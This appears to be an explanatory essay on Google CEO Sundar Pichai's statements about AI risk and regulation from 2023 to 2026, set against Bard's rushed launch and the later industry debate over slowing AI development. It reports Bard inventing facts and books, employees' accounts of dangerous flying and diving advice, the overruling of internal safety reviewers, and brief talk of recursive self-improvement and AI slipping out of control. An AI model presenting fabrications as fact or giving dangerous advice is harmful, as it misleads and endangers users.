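# What Sundar Pichai Said About AI Risk in 2023, as Google Raced to Answer ChatGPT

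## How ChatGPT pushed Google to launch Bard

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In 2023 he warned several times that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm, and he called on governments to regulate it. He spoke on a podcast in March and on American television in April, wrote a newspaper article in May and attended a closed meeting with US senators in September. During those months Google was rushing out a chatbot, Bard, to compete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI, a much smaller company, had released on 30 November 2022. The weight his warnings deserve depends partly on how that rush began and what Google did during it.

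ChatGPT and Bard are chatbots, programs that reply to typed questions in ordinary sentences. Both run on a large language model, a program that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write and answer questions. These models use the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The first version of Bard ran on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google had announced in 2021 and had previously opened to the public only in a restricted form. Because likely-sounding text can be false, a language model sometimes presents a false statement as fact, an error called a hallucination. Google renamed Bard Gemini in early 2024.

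### What Pichai had said before 2023

Pichai was making large claims about AI's importance well before ChatGPT. At Davos in January 2018, he called it "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and "more profound than electricity or fire". He comes across as an optimist in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018), which quotes these remarks. At a town hall event the same year, however, he said that fire "kills people, too" and that people had needed to overcome its downsides, so "we have to be concerned about" AI as well. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, pointed out that by the spring of 2023 he had been using the comparison for five years.

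Pichai had also called for regulation before the race with OpenAI began. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, a Financial Times article of 19 January 2020, Pichai (2020) wrote that he had "no question in my mind that artificial intelligence needs to be regulated" and that "It is too important not to." He had become Alphabet's chief executive the month before. He argued that companies could not simply build new technology and leave its use to market forces, and he named deepfakes (fabricated video or audio) and abuses of facial recognition as the dangers.

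He wanted regulation to be "proportionate", weighing possible harms against social benefits, and to build on existing law where it could, such as Europe's data protection rules and the rules for medical devices. He thought self-driving cars would need new rules. He also asked for "international alignment", meaning agreement between governments. In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system act in accordance with human values and intentions, and Pichai was using the word in that sense by 2023.

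The day after the article appeared, Pichai made the same case in a speech in Brussels. Drozdiak (2020), in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, reported that the European Union was weeks away from presenting its plans for AI legislation, and that an early draft contained binding requirements for "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. Google was also fighting the EU over antitrust fines of more than 8 billion euros, so it had its own reasons to ask for proportionate rules that relied on existing law. Even so, the article is good evidence that Pichai did not start calling for regulation in 2023 because a competitor had overtaken Google. It is much weaker evidence that he feared a catastrophe, since he wrote nothing in it about AI escaping human control and ended by suggesting that "the biggest risk" might be a failure to use AI to improve people's lives.

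### Why Google kept LaMDA back

When Google announced LaMDA in 2021, it warned that people might misuse the model and that the model might reproduce biased, hateful or misleading material. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) describes how few outsiders got to try LaMDA. One was the novelist Robin Sloan, whom Google invited with several other authors to test a writing assistant that ran on the model. Sloan found the tool of little use but thought Google was being "thoughtful and cautious". In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said in an interview that letting people mass-produce material without any controls would not be responsible "at this stage".

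After ChatGPT's release, Google's staff asked whether that caution had been a mistake. One of the most popular questions at a meeting in early December was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had owned LaMDA "for a while" (Newsio, 2022). Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, answered that such models "can make stuff up" and, when unsure of something, might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. Billions of people relied on Google for correct answers, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Dean said Google therefore faced more "reputational risk" and moved "more conservatively than a small startup". Pichai told the same meeting that Google had to be "bold and responsible", a phrase he often repeated over the following months.

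Google also had a commercial reason to delay releasing a chatbot. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, according to the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz, and much of that depends on people clicking links on a results page. People have less reason to click if a chatbot gives them one good answer. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who was running a startup with similar technology, called this a "business model issue". It is hard to tell from outside how much this contributed to the delay and how much Google's stated concern for safety did.

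Pichai did not separate safety from product quality either. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, an episode of their podcast *Hard Fork*, Roose and Newton (2023) asked him how much of Bard's absence in 2022 was due to safety and how much to the product itself. He replied, "It's tough to say", and talked about the difficulty of product engineering. He gave a plainer answer in 2025, quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). He said Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, but the product "still had a lot of issues at that time". That fits what Dean told employees in December 2022. But O'Brien recalled that Google had earlier forced out prominent researchers who were examining the dangers of this technology.

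### The threat to search and the "code red"

Opinions differed on how much danger Google was in. It held at least 90% of the search market, by industry estimates. The Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak wrote in December that language models could weaken Google's position as people's entry point to the internet, but he remained confident in the company. Dexter Thillien of the Economist Intelligence Unit thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate, out of date and expensive to run to endanger Google's main business. The mood inside Google was more anxious, and one executive told the New York Times that the company's response would be make or break for its future.

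In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that ChatGPT's release had led "Google's management" to declare a "code red", a state of emergency in which the company moved teams to AI products. Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to ChatGPT. Staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful uses of Google's products) and other departments would help build and release new AI products until Google's developer conference in May.

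A month later the newspaper attributed the declaration to Pichai himself. "Mr. Pichai declared a 'code red'", it wrote on 20 January 2023, in a sentence that names no source. An extract of the article survives as *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023). Citing a slide presentation and two people who knew of Google's plans, the newspaper reported that the company intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had long left the daily running of the company to Pichai, but he had asked them to come back and help. On the day the article appeared, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs.

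Pichai disputed the January version when Roose and Newton interviewed him at the end of March. When Newton asked about reports that he had declared a code red in December, Pichai laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red", though he allowed that some people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red". He added that he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency". The interview also covered the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months.

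Pichai's denial and the December report can both be true, since other managers may have used the words "code red." The January sentence conflicts with his denial but doesn't disprove it, although other outlets kept repeating it and in 2025 Goldman still credited him with the code red. Whether he used the phrase matters little, because in the same interview he confirmed that he was pressing teams across the company to move quickly and had called in the founders, which is most of what people mean by a code red.

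### From the announcement to the March opening

Google gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz, which drew on Wired's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. One of them, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who went on to run the Gemini app, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Google took 68 days from ChatGPT's release to announce its chatbot and 111 days to open it to the public.

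*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) introduced Bard on 6 February 2023 as an "experimental conversational AI service". Google offered it at first only to "trusted testers", with a wider release planned within weeks. Bard would run on a lightweight version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and so could serve more people. Google would combine the testers' comments with its own testing until Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". The post also contained a section headed "Bold and responsible".

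On Tuesday Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI with around $10 billion, presented a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's functions, which a limited number of people could already use. Google held its own presentation on Wednesday, and just before it began, Reuters reported a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. In the advertisement, Bard was asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope a parent could describe to a nine-year-old. One of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. But the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first ones in 2004, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.

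This was an ordinary hallucination, of the kind Dean had described to employees two months earlier. On its own, it is weak evidence about whether Bard was dangerous, but stronger evidence of how fast Google was working. Google had chosen the example itself, and Pichai had used the same question in his blog post, yet nobody had caught the error before the advertisement went out. A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that the company was starting its programme with outside testers that week.

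Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Its shares were down by as much as 9% during trading and ended the day down 7.7%, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023), which is consistent with reports of either an 8% or a 9% fall. Further losses on Thursday brought the total to about $170 billion. The telescope error was probably not the only cause, though many accounts treat it as such. Google's presentation had also disappointed investors because it didn't explain how or when the company would add Bard to its search engine, and Microsoft had just shown a similar product.

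Many Google employees blamed Pichai. On Memegen, an internal forum for jokes and complaints, they called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley". Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023) quoted a popular post beginning "Dear Sundar", in which an employee called both the launch and the layoffs "myopic" and asked him to return to "a long-term outlook". The posts are a poor measure of opinion across the company, because such a forum attracts discontented employees and the job cuts were three weeks old. But the employees complaining about haste could see some of the work from the inside.

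In mid-February Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's head of search, asked employees to rewrite Bard's bad answers on subjects they knew well, and Pichai asked them to spend time testing it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Gemini* lists 80,000 staff responses. Some employees still had doubts at a staff meeting on 2 March, according to *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which draws on CNBC's account of a recording. One called the first demonstration "demoralizing", and another wrote that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai said he disagreed with the premise and that Google had been working on AI for a long time. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told staff that Bard "has not launched" and "is not search", but conceded that Google could not stop people from using it that way.

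On 21 March Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and the United Kingdom, through a waiting list. The company still described it as an experiment and warned users on the page to treat its replies with caution. Reviewers were lukewarm. The following week, Pichai told Roose and Newton that Bard was like "a souped-up Civic" that Google had entered in a race against more powerful cars, and said he had not wanted to release a stronger model until Google was sure it could handle one. He also said Google might upgrade Bard to PaLM, a more capable model, by the time the episode came out.

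The small model, the waiting list and the warnings were signs of restraint, but OpenAI and Microsoft had largely set Google's timetable. In April, a dispute arose over whether Google had also weakened its safety review to meet that timetable. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in turn declared a code red over the advance of Google's Gemini.

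## The March podcast: a pause, human extinction and reasons for hope

The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* published its interview with Pichai on 31 March 2023, ten days after Google opened Bard to the public. Much of the conversation was about products, but Roose and Newton also asked him whether Google would pause its work and whether AI could destroy humanity.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had released the pause letter days earlier. More than 1,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and some employees of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. They wanted a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit them, according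 to *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). If the laboratories could not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

### The reply on a pause

Pichai began by saying there was "merit to be concerned" and recalled that Musk had already been deeply worried about AI safety when they talked eight years earlier. He did not agree with every detail of the letter but thought "the spirit of it is worth being out there". He mentioned as a precedent the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where the biologist Paul Berg and other experts discussed voluntary rules for work on recombinant DNA.

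According to the transcript in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, Roose then asked whether Google itself would pause. Pichai said he was not sure how anyone would do that. Roose suggested an email telling Google's engineers to take a six-month break. Pichai objected that this would mean little "if others aren't doing that", and Roose called it a collective action problem. Pichai agreed in substance, saying "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He guessed that the signatories had meant to start a conversation, and he wanted more time to think.

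A collective action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause, and each scores the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Pulling ahead while the other pauses scores 4, and pausing while the other pulls ahead scores 1. A joint pause scores 3 and a joint race scores 2, because the race is more dangerous.

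| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or continues (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although a joint pause would have given them 3 each. A government can change this by punishing any company that continues. A 2-point penalty cuts the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2 and for continuing together from 2 to 0, so both companies then do better by pausing.

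Pichai's reply is a better answer to Roose's email than to the letter. It is a strong argument against Google pausing alone. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, Google was behind, and a break for Google's engineers would not have stopped anyone else from training a larger model. A break might also have eased the pressure on Google's rivals a little. But the signatories had asked every laboratory to stop, and had asked governments to step in if the laboratories did not.

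In his reply, Pichai also did not explain why Google had not sought a joint pause. He could have said that Google would stop if OpenAI and the other leading laboratories did. In the example above, such an offer would leave A no worse off, because A carries on if B refuses. He could also have asked governments to arrange a pause, since he had just said that only they could make one work. He did neither in the interview, and Mollman noted that Pichai supported regulation but not a moratorium.

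Commercial interest does not fully explain this. The proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so if Google's best models were weaker, Google could have kept improving them while OpenAI paused. Pichai may have thought the danger was not yet great enough to justify a pause. Asked whether OpenAI had been reckless to release ChatGPT when it did, he said no, and called it reasonable to release such systems early so that society has time to adapt.

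The precedent Pichai cited makes his claim about governments look too sweeping. In 1974, before the Asilomar conference, Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and they did so without a law requiring it. But those biologists were not companies competing for customers, and there were far fewer of them to monitor. Pichai saw some merit in companies knowing what their competitors were doing, which any joint pause would require, but he thought this would be hard to arrange worldwide.

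### The chance that AI destroys humanity

Newton asked Pichai whether the industry was heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Pichai said it "almost doesn't matter", because systems would become capable of enormous benefits and "real harm" whether or not anyone called them AGI. His example of harm was disinformation at scale, which is far less severe than human extinction.

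Roose then asked him how likely it was that a more advanced AI would lead to humanity's destruction. Pichai gave no number. "There is a spectrum of possibilities," he said, and Roose's scenario was one of them. He said some people thought language models were just statistical programs, while others saw powerful and unexpected abilities in them. Progress might stop after two more generations of models, he said, though he doubted it, or the models might improve greatly within two years.

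This was a real concession from the head of a company building the technology, because he could have dismissed the idea as science fiction. But it was so vague that someone who puts the chance at one in a million could have given the same answer as someone who puts it at one in three, and those two people would presumably disagree about a pause.

He also compared AI with climate change, saying that both affect everyone and that "you can't unilaterally get safety in AI". This gave him hope, because he thought everyone affected would eventually care and respond together. "I would never dismiss any of the concerns," he added.

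Roose objected that Pichai was telling people to be concerned about AI while also saying that their concern made him less concerned. Pichai replied that people get things wrong when they don't worry about them, because they are then taken by surprise. He said he was both concerned and "incredibly" optimistic, and that the number of important people who were worried gave him hope that society would deal with the problem.

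That reasoning is consistent. A town whose residents fear fire is more likely to pay for a fire brigade, so a visitor may reasonably feel safer there than in a town where nobody thinks about fire. But the fear protects the town only if the residents do pay, and Pichai's argument likewise needs worry to lead to action. He had explained a few minutes earlier why it might not, since each company can share the worry and still keep going because the others do. Climate change is also an awkward example for an optimist, because by 2023 people had worried about it for decades and global emissions were still rising.

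Newton also asked what it was like to hear one group demand that Google move faster while another warned of catastrophe. Pichai admitted to "some whiplash" and said Google would sometimes hold products back.

### "Pretty high": the answer in June 2025

Pichai got the extinction question again in June 2025, from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who put his own "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys human civilisation, at about 10%. Pichai again gave no number, but he went further than he had in 2023, saying "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" and that he had "a lot of faith in humanity" to rise to the moment, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*.

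The remark is easy to misread when quoted alone. Pichai had just been reasoning about what would happen if p(doom) were high, so he may have been continuing that supposition rather than giving his own estimate. The natural reading is still that he thought the danger would be serious if people did nothing, and that he expected them to act. He described a "self-modulating aspect" in which the higher the risk is, the more people agree on preventing it, which lowers the risk.

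This is a more developed version of the 2023 argument, with the same weakness. It works if the danger becomes visible while there is still time to act, and if people who agree about the danger can also agree on what to do. Pichai acknowledged part of the difficulty when he said that a large organisation can achieve almost anything once its members' incentives line up, but that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way".

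### Racing and self-improvement in May 2026

When Pichai returned to *Hard Fork* in May 2026, the hosts asked him about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. They asked whether companies could do it safely and whether he could see it coming. He said progress was a continuum and that Google's coding agents could already build a simple operating system from scratch in about 12 hours, but he did not think "we are there yet" with recursive self-improvement as people usually describe it. He expected it to bring another level of acceleration, with "a lot of implications", but did not say whether it would be safe.

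Asked whether Google had a plan for that moment, Pichai said any responsible lab approaching it would consult well beyond its own staff. "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI," he added, according to the transcript of Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026). He did not say what test would show that the moment had come, whom Google would have to consult or what it would then do.

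In 2023 he had told the same hosts he was concerned when people talked about AI as a "race" and about "being first". In 2026 he still opposed racing, but he thought the need to avoid it would come at a later stage. Meanwhile Google was competing hard in coding, the skill that self-improvement depends on most. Pichai said in the same interview that the company was "a bit behind" in coding by AI agents, that coding was "very foundational in everything we do" and that Google's internal use of its coding tools was doubling every week. He could not say whether AGI was three to five years away or five to ten, but recent progress had made him think it was "on the closer side".

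### The slowdown statements of September 2026

Pichai's 2023 objection reappeared in July 2026, when senior employees of several leading AI laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading companies should pace their work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, to test the most advanced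 models for dangers to national security.

Hassabis went further than Pichai had in 2023 by publicly backing a coordinated slowdown before any government had arranged one. But he did not commit Google to a date or limit, and Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei had also asked laboratories to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to this by 16 September but mentions no such commitment from Google. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected coordination and said each company should make its own models safe.

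Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by agreeing to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

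The lawsuit partly supports what Pichai said in 2023. Companies that arrange a pause among themselves run a legal risk, which is why Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions, but Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may lobby governments for a pause, which suggests that antitrust law need not have stopped Pichai from publicly asking for one in 2023.

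Government help looked unlikely in any case. President Donald Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. Even a pause by every American company would leave out the Chinese ones. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as far as their companies' lead over China allowed.

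On the *Big Technology Podcast* the following month, Pichai said DeepMind's most advanced research has first claim on Google's computing capacity, even when that limits cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). A Chinese account of the interview, 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, adds that he thought recursive self-improvement was still far from an endgame in which AI slips out of control. He also gave self-improvement as a reason to stay at the front of the field, because companies now use each model to help build the next, so a weaker model today means a weaker successor. If he is right, a company that slows down alone falls further behind with every new model, and the incentive to keep going is stronger than it was when Roose suggested the email.

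## The April 60 Minutes interview, tested against Bard's launch

On 16 April 2023, 26 days after Google opened Bard to the public, the CBS newsmagazine *60 Minutes* broadcast a long report on Google's AI work. The correspondent Scott Pelley interviewed Pichai in California and Demis Hassabis at DeepMind in London. He also spoke to James Manyika, a Google senior vice president whose job was to think about how people and AI would live together. In *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, Fordyce and Murray (2023) saw the interview as publicity by a worried and usually "press-shy" company, and thought Pichai was taking "the high road" by talking openly about the technology's faults.

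### What Pichai said on air

Pelley first asked whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai's answer was partly no, because "there seems to be a mismatch" between how fast institutions adapt and how fast the technology changes, according to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* He was also optimistic because people had started worrying so early, as he had told *Hard Fork* two weeks before. Near the end of the programme he said it was clear to him that within ten years there would be "some form of very capable intelligence", and that "we need to adapt as a society for it".

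When Pelley asked Hassabis whether change would outrun people's ability to adapt, Hassabis said "I don't think so", called humans "an infinitely adaptable species" and gave smartphones as an example. A commentator at the University of Technology Sydney objected that smartphones and social media had caused many social problems, which had taken effort to deal with.

Pichai described disinformation in more detail than any other danger. He said AI would make the problem much bigger because it would be easy to create a video of him or Pelley saying something they never said. On a societal scale, he said, such videos could "cause a lot of harm." Pelley did not ask about human extinction on air, and Pichai did not bring it up.

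Pichai did talk about alignment, and included morality among the human values that AI systems should follow. He thought the work needed social scientists, ethicists and philosophers as well as engineers, and that society had to settle these questions as it went along. "It's not for a company to decide," he said. Pelley told viewers that Pichai wanted regulations for AI in the economy, laws to punish abuse and treaties between nations, but Pichai did not ask for any of these in his own words in the broadcast.

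### Where the "up at night" line comes from

The best-known line from the interview was not in the broadcast. Newspapers around the world quoted Pichai as saying, "So does that keep me up at night? Absolutely," but the line appears in neither CBS's transcript nor Rev's time-stamped one, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. It almost certainly comes from an extra clip that CBS News posted online, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*, whose caption quotes Pelley asking, "What keeps you up at night around this issue of AI?"

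Bloomberg News' *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* attributed the answer to "an interview broadcast Sunday", and City A.M.'s *How AI is proving a virtual nightmare for Google boss who admits* credited the programme that "aired on Sunday". So Pichai did give the answer to *60 Minutes*, but people who watched only the broadcast did not hear it.

Bloomberg printed the fullest version of the answer. Pichai began with "the urgency to work and deploy it in a beneficial way", then said that AI could be very harmful "if deployed wrongly" and that "we don't have all the answers there yet". The Independent's *Google chief’s ominous warning about AI’s threat to humanity* left out the first part, which makes the rest sound darker. In the full answer, he was losing sleep over both getting useful AI to people and the harm it might do, and he did not mention a threat to humanity's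 survival.

Several other remarks that reporters credited to the programme are also missing from the transcripts. Prakash quoted him calling the fight against deepfakes a "cat and mouse game", like Gmail's long struggle with spam. He said Google would have to keep improving its detection, but that this might not be enough, and that people who made harmful deepfakes would have to face consequences. The Hindu reported that he wanted companies to avoid "race conditions", in which they compete to launch first. He also told Pelley, as he had told *Hard Fork*, that OpenAI's case for releasing such systems early was reasonable. Google could use the same argument to defend releasing Bard.

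It is less clear who first compared rules for AI with nuclear arms treaties. City A.M. reported that Pichai had called for scrutiny similar to the frameworks for nuclear arms, and the UTS commentator also credited him with the idea. Neither transcript mentions nuclear weapons. The comparison may come from another extra clip, in which he said "over time we would need to figure out global frameworks", according to the captions in CBS News' *7/9/2023* (2023). Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations in 60 Minutes* describes a clip in which he said AI would threaten national security, most countries would come to use it and treaties would follow. Its description does not mention nuclear arms. Pichai, Pelley or a journalist could have made the comparison first, so "global frameworks" is the safest phrase to attribute to him.

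### The "black box" and the Bengali claim

The broadcast also covered "emergent properties", abilities a model develops that its engineers did not train it to have. Pelley gave the example of a Google program that had adapted "on its own" to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that after very little prompting, "it can now translate all of Bengali". When Pichai next spoke in the edited programme, he said people in the field call this a "black box" because they cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer or gets something wrong.

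Pelley's example was wrong on the main point, because Google had trained the program on Bengali. The program was PaLM, not Bard, a CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2021, posted a datasheet for PaLM that listed Bengali as 0.026% of its training data, according to TweakTown. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so that share would be roughly 200 million tokens, enough to fill hundreds of books.

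Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise. Its spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. PaLM "learned these emergent capabilities on its own", he said. This claim is narrower and much less surprising than what viewers had heard. It is also believable, since a model trained on a lot of text in two languages can learn to translate between them without being trained specifically to translate.

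CBS deserves most of the blame for the false statement. Pelley said it, and Fox News reported that *60 Minutes* repeated on Twitter that the program had spoken a language "it was never trained to know". Manyika did not say on air that PaLM had never seen Bengali, but he did exaggerate. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, asked how anyone could test whether a model translates "all of Bengali", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*. Mitchell suspected that Google did not understand its own system and had an incentive not to.

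Pelley then objected that Google did not fully understand how its AI worked and yet had "turned it loose on society". Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because companies do not release human minds on society.

She was right that the comparison does not answer the question. Pichai could have argued instead that people often rely on things they cannot fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did to patients. The same reasoning could justify releasing a chatbot only if the company has tested it well. Within days of the broadcast, Google employees were publicly disputing how well the company had tested Bard.

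### Was Bard safe as "an experiment in a limited way"?

When Pelley asked whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai said "I think so", given that Google had launched it "as an experiment in a limited way". He added that everyone had to be responsible at each step.

Bloomberg soon published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal also ran it as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the public launch, and one concluded that it was "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause "serious injury or death". In February, an employee had written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please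 do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

The more serious allegation concerned the formal review of Bard by Google's AI governance team, which was responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March, members of the team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled it. Bard opened to the public soon afterwards.

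Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to her reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In the statement Bloomberg quoted, she did not deny that her reviewers had thought Bard was not ready.

Pichai's answer to Pelley relied on the same idea of a limited experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders chose the word "experiment" in December because they thought the public might then forgive a product's faults. That month, Gennai also told her group that some standards could drop to speed up releases. Products would still need a full score on child safety, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. A company can reasonably accept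 less than perfection in a test product, but lowering the standard because a competitor has launched first is harder to defend.

Google's safety staff had little power to slow product releases. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, although some subjects, such as biometrics and children, required one. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it.

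Wired returned to the story in March 2025. According to the summary in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), Wired found that safety reviews normally took months and that Google had pushed to shorten Bard's. Reviewers worked evenings and weekends but could not keep up with new models and features, and managers overruled them when they tried to delay the launch. A former employee said early prototypes had relied on racial stereotypes, describing anyone with an Indian name as a "Bollywood actor".

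Google told Wired that no team "that had a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against it. This does not necessarily contradict the former employees. If senior leaders made the final decision, as Gennai said, her reviewers may have had no formal power to block a launch, and the denial would not cover their objection. Bloomberg and Wired may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent. But both described overruled warnings, and Google's replies do not rule them out.

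Some evidence also supports Google. In a memo to staff, Pichai wrote that about 80,000 employees had helped test Bard (Business Today, *'Things can go wrong'*, 2023) and warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023). Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Neither investigation described a case of Bard injuring anyone. The large number of testers is only modestly reassuring, because testing helps only if the company acts on what the testers find, and the complaints about planes and scuba diving came from employees who had tried the product.

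Pichai and the reviewers could both have been right. If one conversation in 100,000 led someone to follow dangerous advice, a trial with 100,000 conversations would produce about one such case, and a worldwide service with 100 million would produce about 1,000. The trial could be fairly safe for society, which is what Pelley had asked about, even though the chatbot was unsafe for some of its users, but only while the trial stayed small.

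The launch also fits badly with Pichai's remark that "It's not for a company to decide". A few senior people at Google decided that Bard was safe enough. Pichai was not being plainly hypocritical, because he was speaking about the values that AI systems should have, and no law required Google to ask anyone else. But if a company should not settle such questions alone, there was a case for letting outsiders judge Bard's risks before the launch. Neither Gennai nor Google's spokespeople mentioned any outsiders who had a say in the decision.

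### The stronger models Google held back

Pelley also reported that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard, which could reason, plan and connect to internet search, for further testing. When he asked whether the aim was to let society get used to the technology, Pichai said that was "one part of it". Google also wanted feedback from users and "more robust safety layers" before releasing more capable models. Pichai had made the same point on *Hard Fork* with his "souped-up Civic" remark.

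Google had stronger models than the one it released, so the claim was true. But besides safety, Pichai also gave LaMDA's modest computing needs as a reason for starting small, as ForkLog notes.

The restraint did not last long either. Pichai had told *Hard Fork* in March that an upgrade to PaLM might be days away. On 10 May, 24 days after the broadcast, Google announced that it was moving Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, dropping the waiting list, and opening the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories. Bard's limited phase had lasted 50 days, which was enough time to collect feedback and fix some faults but hardly enough for society to adapt, especially if institutions move as slowly as Pichai had told Pelley they do.

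### Two predictions: hallucination and radiology

One of the faults Pelley raised was hallucination. Manyika had asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote an essay and recommended five books, none of which existed. One was *The Inflation Wars*, which Bard attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist. Pichai said that no one in the field had solved the problem and that whether anyone could was "a matter of intense debate". He predicted only that "we'll make progress".

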